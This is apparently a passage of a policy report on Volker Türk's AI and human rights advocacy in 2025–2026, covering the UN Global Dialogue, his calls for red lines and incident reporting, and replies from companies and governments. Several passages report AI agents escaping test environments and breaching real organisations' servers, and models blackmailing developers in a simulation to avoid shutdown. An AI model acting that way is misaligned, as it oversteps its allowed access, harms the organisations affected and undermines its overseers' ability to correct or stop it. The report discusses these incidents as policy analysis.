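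The Working Group's report was mostly about organisations that buy AI rather than build it. Its basic point was that a government or company stays responsible for respecting human rights when it uses a system someone else developed. The Working Group counted more than 1,000 AI standards and more than 50 sets of governance principles worldwide, but found significant gaps in the laws on buying and using AI. It noted that the EU's AI Act allows companies to export systems banned inside the EU. It also mentioned calls for a worldwide treaty on AI and human rights, but states were not negotiating one in any of these UN processes.

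### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create the 40-expert Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Iraq's delegate, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, stressed sovereignty, equity and capacity building. He warned that the group's "considerable flexibility" in the talks did not mean it had given up these priorities. Denmark spoke for the EU, which cared most about the panel's scientific independence and the involvement of people outside government. Both speeches appear in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

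Human rights were somewhat less prominent in the final text for the Dialogue than in the first proposal. The Advisory Body had wanted governments to share practices that help development "while furthering respect, protection and fulfilment of all human rights". Under the mandate quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* (2026), governments also share practices, but the stated aims are the UN's development goals and closing digital divides. States listed human rights, transparency and human oversight as topics for discussion. This still gave OHCHR a basis for raising human rights, though a weaker one than if they had been part of the Dialogue's purpose.

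About 4,000 people from more than 170 countries came to the first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. OHCHR and the World Bank led the UN's preparations for the session on human rights, and Peggy Hicks of OHCHR ran it. Türk gave the opening speech.

Türk began by saying that a new drug can take 10 to 15 years to get through trials and official review, and asked whether governments were taking the same care with AI. He asked why regulation in the public interest was "even up for debate", and compared the delay to the years lost on climate change. The full speech is in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*.

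Türk's comparison with medicine implies stricter regulation than he asked for. Drug regulators can keep a product off the market until its maker has shown that it works and is safe. Türk asked for human rights due diligence, impact assessments, data protection and transparency, but he did not propose an agency to approve AI systems before release. He also denied that regulation and innovation conflict, arguing that people trust medicines, cars and aircraft because of safety standards. Trust is a real benefit, but his own figure of 10 to 15 years shows that the standards also cause delay, which harms, among others, patients waiting for a drug that works. He would have done better to argue that the benefits justify the delay.

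Türk was much more precise about human oversight, which he said must not be "just a rubber stamp". By his definition, an identified person needs the authority, competence, time, independence and power to change a system's decisions or stop it. A regulator could check for these. Suppose an immigration officer has to approve 200 automated recommendations in an eight-hour day. That leaves 2.4 minutes for each, and one of them might send someone back to a country where they face torture, an example Türk used. The officer may be competent and have full authority to overrule the software, but the oversight fails because there is not enough time.

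Morocco's minister, Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, questioned whether existing law is enough, saying that human rights seem insufficient for a technology that spreads so fast. She gave the example of an algorithm that manipulates a child's psychology, which is hard to measure or even notice. She pointed to Chile, where legislators had proposed a law against cognitive manipulation in the early 2020s. Sima Bahous, the head of UN Women, took the opposite view in the same discussion. She thought the principles were well established but implementation and accountability were missing.

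Bahous seems closer to the truth, at least on this example. The covenant already protects freedom of thought, and states have duties to protect children. The difficulty is proving that hidden manipulation happened. A new right would not make that easier, though access to a company's internal tests might.

Sonia Livingstone, a member of the Scientific Panel, presented some of its preliminary findings. She said that in many everyday settings, such as homes, schools and workplaces, the evidence of human rights violations was much more compelling than the evidence of benefits to human rights. She added that AI still held substantial promise in specialist fields. In 11 countries of the Global South, up to one child per classroom reported that someone had used AI to make sexually explicit deepfakes of them, according to the United Nations' *GENEVA / AI SAFETY ACCOUNTABILITY* (2026).

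These findings support Türk's case that AI is already causing harm. They do not measure AI's overall effect on people's lives, because human rights evidence is unlikely to include benefits such as a student learning algebra from a chatbot.

Some of the governments present were already making law. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, described his country's AI supervision agency and the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes. He warned that without action the Global South would end up as a "battery" for the great powers. Canada's ambassador, David Lametti, described a proposed law that would require companies to prove a chatbot is safe before children could use it. That requirement is much closer to drug regulation than anything in Türk's speech, although it would protect only children.

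The Dialogue could not adopt rules. Its two chairs were to summarise the discussions, and the next meeting is due in New York in May 2027. The day after the Dialogue, OHCHR's B-Tech Project, which works with companies, and BSR, a sustainable business organisation, launched a joint effort to build human rights due diligence into the design of AI products, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026).

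## Red lines and existential risk: Türk's demands and the replies, November 2025 to December 2026

Two months after the Dialogue, Türk told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. Until then he had mostly discussed AI as a source of discrimination, surveillance and disinformation. He now wanted the countries behind the most powerful systems to agree on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that they would never permit. A week later he made more detailed demands in an open letter to governments and AI companies.

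### From misuse to loss of control

In November 2025 Türk returned to the UN's business forum in Geneva and compared generative AI to Frankenstein's monster, though he was mainly worried about people misusing AI deliberately, rather than losing control of it. According to Kurdistan24's *UN Rights Chief Warns Generative AI Could Become “A Modern-Day Frankenstein's Monster”*, he warned that exploiting it for political or economic gain could "manipulate, distort, and distract". He saw threats to privacy, political participation, free expression and the right to work. His remedies applied to business in general, not specifically to AI. UN News (2025) reported that he announced an OHCHR helpdesk for governments, companies and civil society, and he also reaffirmed his support for a binding treaty on business and human rights.

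In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in India, Türk still considered inequity, bias and discrimination the biggest human rights risk from AI's rapid spread, according to Sharma's *UN rights chief* (2026). He made the comparison with drug testing he would repeat in July, and asked for human rights impact assessments while companies are still designing their systems.

Türk won a second four-year term in July despite opposition from the United States and Russia, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*. The term was due to begin in October, according to Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026).

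He spoke to the Council on 7 September. The UN's recording, Türk's *HRC63* (2026), lasts about 31 minutes. The main passage on AI is roughly 350 words long, compared with 47 in his March 2024 speech. He said he shared the concerns of "industry insiders" that advanced AI could pose an existential risk, a term that usually means human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. He called for "cast-iron guarantees" on safety and security "before it is too late".

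He then made three demands, which he described as a minimum. He called for countries that host AI, and those involved in its supply chains, to agree on red lines. He also called for independent verification and "much stronger collaboration on security within the industry". The last demand is addressed to companies, not governments.

Türk named no incidents, but Gizmodo linked his remarks to two sets of break-ins and to Anthropic's research on blackmail. OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and breached the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. These break-ins affected real organisations, but the blackmail happened in a simulation that Anthropic had designed to see what models would do under pressure, so it is weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

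Türk did not explain how such behaviour might endanger humanity. According to The Nightly, a spokeswoman for his office said that failures of powerful AI could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. Such disruption would be very serious, but it would not amount to human extinction.

### What the red lines would forbid

Türk did not say what the red lines should be. He came closest when he said that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off.

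That is a red line about how a model behaves, which is harder to enforce than one about how people use it. A government can obey a ban on social scoring by deciding not to score anyone, but a developer cannot guarantee by decision alone that its model will never escape, and may discover that the model is able to escape only when it does. The rule would therefore need a test for the behaviour and a consequence for failing it. The developer might have to withdraw the model, stop training it, or just fix the problem and tell a regulator. These consequences vary greatly in severity, and Türk did not choose between them. Taken literally, his remark would also have ruled out many products already on sale, since models from several companies resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's experiment.

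Others had been more specific. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists at leading AI companies, asked governments to have red lines in place by the end of 2026. According to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025), the campaign's suggestions included keeping AI from commanding nuclear weapons and banning lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

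Türk backed one of these bans elsewhere in his speech. He was horrified by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August, and noted that Ukraine had reportedly tested such weapons too. He joined calls for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement, the clearest limit on technology in the speech.

According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, which covers OHCHR's June 2026 study on digital technology, the office wants states to refrain from using some systems, or prohibit particular uses, where they cannot reduce the risks enough. It listed policing, border control, migration, welfare and the military as areas that may need stricter limits. A government could look for unacceptable uses in those areas, but it would still have to decide which ones to ban. Türk's 2023 letter to the EU was more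 precise because it named practices to prohibit.

It is also unsettled who should draw the lines. In July, OHCHR had co-hosted a session in Geneva on putting AI red lines into practice. According to the Global Network Initiative, participants at the wider gathering wanted the knowledge of diverse and affected communities to shape the lines. In September, Türk asked a much smaller group, the host and supply-chain countries, to start.

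That makes practical sense because most governments have no frontier AI company (a maker of the most capable models) to regulate, but some have influence over the hardware. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the dominant maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. An agreement that included such countries could put pressure on a host state that refused to join, although Türk did not say whether he had this in mind. But a few rich countries would again be writing rules for everyone, which the UN's advisory body had complained about in 2024.

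### The open letter

In his letter, published on 14 September, Türk wrote that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient" to address existing harms or to stop advanced models from getting around human safeguards, according to UN News' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’: Türk* (2026). He wanted countries with frontier AI companies to make those companies report serious incidents and carry out human rights due diligence, and to have AI capabilities verified.

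Türk had already called for mandatory due diligence in his 2024 Vision Statement, but the duty to report incidents was new. The public had learned of the summer's escapes from announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic, and a regulator that depends on such announcements knows only what companies choose to publish. Reporting would also help with the security cooperation that Türk wanted. If one company finds that its agents can escape through a flaw in widely used software, its competitors are exposed to the same flaw until somebody tells them.

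The scope of a reporting duty depends on which harms count as serious. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that American bills on frontier AI set high thresholds for catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The EU also counts violations of rights, disruption of infrastructure and environmental harm. If a recruitment model wrongly rejected 10,000 disabled applicants, nobody would die and the losses might be well under $1 billion, so a reporting duty based on the American definition would not cover it. Türk wrote that AI's risks should be judged primarily by their impact on human rights, which favours the EU's broader definition.

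Some of what Türk asked for was already law. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, and California also has a reporting duty for frontier developers. Türk was asking other host states to adopt similar rules as much as he was proposing new ones.

Verifying capabilities, his other new demand, is technically harder. Testers can show that a model is able to break into a network by getting it to do so. If they fail, the model may be incapable, or they may have had too little time, poor tools or a version with its safeguards switched on. Independent testers therefore need deep access to the model, and need to retest it when the developer improves it. Neither UN News nor AFP's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reported who Türk thought should do the testing, or what score should keep a model off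 the market.

Türk also argued that the "handful of States" with leading frontier companies have a "particular obligation" to make those companies act responsibly and hold them accountable if they do not. The moral argument is strong, because these governments have power over the companies that other governments lack, but the legal argument is weaker. According to the UN's commentary on the Guiding Principles, human rights law allows states to regulate what their companies do abroad but does not generally require it. If an American model harms people in Kenya, the United States can easily deny that it had a legal duty to prevent the harm.

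Türk wrote that unchecked AI development threatens the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security. Two covenants protect these rights, and the two main host states, the United States and China, have each ratified only one of them. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which covers life, privacy and security of the person, but China has only signed it. Food and health come under a separate covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, which China has ratified and the United States has not. This makes Türk's appeal to a common body of human rights law harder to apply in the two countries that matter most.

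He asked the two governments to align their approaches so that competition between them does not encourage a "race to the bottom". Each may accept strict rules if it expects the other to do the same, but will hesitate if it thinks its companies would fall behind. A promise alone would not reassure either government, so alignment depends on verification. The speech and the news reports of the letter do not specify what form an agreement should take or how each side would check the other. He urged states and companies to work through multilateral forums but, as far as AFP reported, did not propose a specific treaty.

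### What the companies said

Two days before the letter, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies should keep developing AI but take the time needed for safeguards to catch up. He wanted outside evaluation of models, more coordination between AI companies and cooperation between governments. UN News reported that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI said they agreed. AFP described the proposal as a coordinated slowdown and named Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI among its supporters.

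Amodei was writing amid a public outcry after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. He was not replying to Türk, and the idea was older than Türk's speech. In July Amodei had joined 1,133 other people working at frontier AI companies in calling for tools that could slow automated AI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories wanted a way to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

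Neither UN News nor AFP reported any company answering Türk directly, though both stories appeared on the day he released the letter. Türk did answer Amodei, welcoming the proposal and self-regulation generally but insisting that governments must also act.

The companies' position was closer to Türk's than it had been in 2024, and the executives' support makes it harder to dismiss safeguards as hostile to innovation. But he and the companies still disagreed about who should be in charge. Borak reported in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (2026) that, at the start of September, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were arguing for industry-led standards alongside government oversight. They too said they wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

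Industry leadership has an advantage because the companies know their models best and can revise a standard faster than a parliament can amend a law. However, a company that helps write a standard has an interest in one it can already meet. A voluntary slowdown is also fragile. If four companies agree to wait six months and one secretly keeps training, it gains a lead over the other three. The legal duty with independent checks that Türk proposes would address that problem within one country but not competition from abroad, so he also needs the United States and China to cooperate.

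Türk separately objected that a slowdown, even if it worked, would leave a few executives deciding how fast the technology should advance. In his speech he complained that a "handful of men" had almost unlimited power over AI, and in the letter he wrote that no company should decide alone which risks the world must accept. He repeated the argument in November, saying that a few technology companies rule AI in a medieval way, according to Euronews' *UN-Menschenrechtschef Türk* (2026).

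### What governments did

The United States, the most important host state, had opposed Türk's second term and was a difficult audience for him. Fortune reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models and selectively allowing their release, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. So Washington could already keep a powerful model off the market, but it did so without the kind of public, rights-based rules that Türk wanted.

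The sponsors of three existing American state laws on frontier AI were closer to Türk's position. On 3 September, four days before his speech, they called the recent incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They feared for digital infrastructure and essential systems if researchers cannot reliably stop models from going rogue.

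At the Human Rights Council, governments responded to Türk's whole speech in a general debate, where AI was one of many topics, including more than 60 wars. Malta, for example, thanked him for his update and then turned to his visit to Lebanon.

Several countries had their own AI initiatives at the session, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). In his speech, Türk named Angola, Myanmar and Serbia among the countries where digital surveillance is becoming a more powerful tool of repression.

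### Existential risk and present harms

Human rights groups have often distrusted talk of AI destroying humanity. In 2023, after more than 350 AI professionals signed a statement on extinction, Amnesty International (2023) saw a "brutal double irony" in it, because some signatories ran the companies building the technology and those companies already had the power to prevent harm. Amnesty pointed them to human rights due diligence. The philosopher Émile Torres went further in Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, arguing that people who now feared superhuman AI had helped create the danger by promoting it as humanity's salvation.

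Türk is open to this criticism because he cited industry insiders as his authority. But whether the warnings are right matters more than who first raised them, and the evidence has changed since 2023. Models have now broken into real organisations' systems during tests. This makes loss of control much harder to dismiss as science fiction, though it does not show that AI will kill everyone.

The stakes also justify some attention even if the danger is unlikely. Another Anthropic employee put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, AFP reported. Even if that is a hundred times too high and the real figure is 0.1%, the expected loss in a population of 8 billion would be 8 million lives. The estimate is a personal judgement that nobody can check against past cases, so it would be a poor basis for precise policy. But it is a good reason to require testing and incident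 reports, which are a small burden by comparison.

Türk himself refused to choose between addressing existing harms and runaway models. In the letter he treated both as results of the same failure to regulate, and wrote that AI safety means protecting people, communities and institutions now as well as future generations. He also wrote of "existential risks to every aspect of our lives", which uses the term so broadly that it no longer distinguishes extinction from a serious loss of privacy. That phrase doesn't help a regulator with ten inspectors decide whether to send them to a frontier laboratory or a welfare office.

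The critics have a point about publicity. Reuters, Euronews and UN News all put existential risk in their headlines about the September speech, although Türk had also asked governments to consider AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment. Yet it is doubtful that the emphasis on existential risk took attention from those subjects, because UN News left AI out of its story on his March 2024 speech, when existential risk was not the subject.

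The effect on legislation is a more serious concern. Reporting duties and capability tests for frontier companies would not help a family whose benefits stop because a small contractor's software wrongly flagged them for fraud. The contractor is not a frontier company, and its software may be too simple to raise fears of it escaping. OHCHR's June study addresses that case. CADE reported that the office asked for public registers of the AI systems governments use, a right to contest decisions made with AI, and access to human review. A government that adopted only Türk's September demands on frontier AI would give that family none of these protections.
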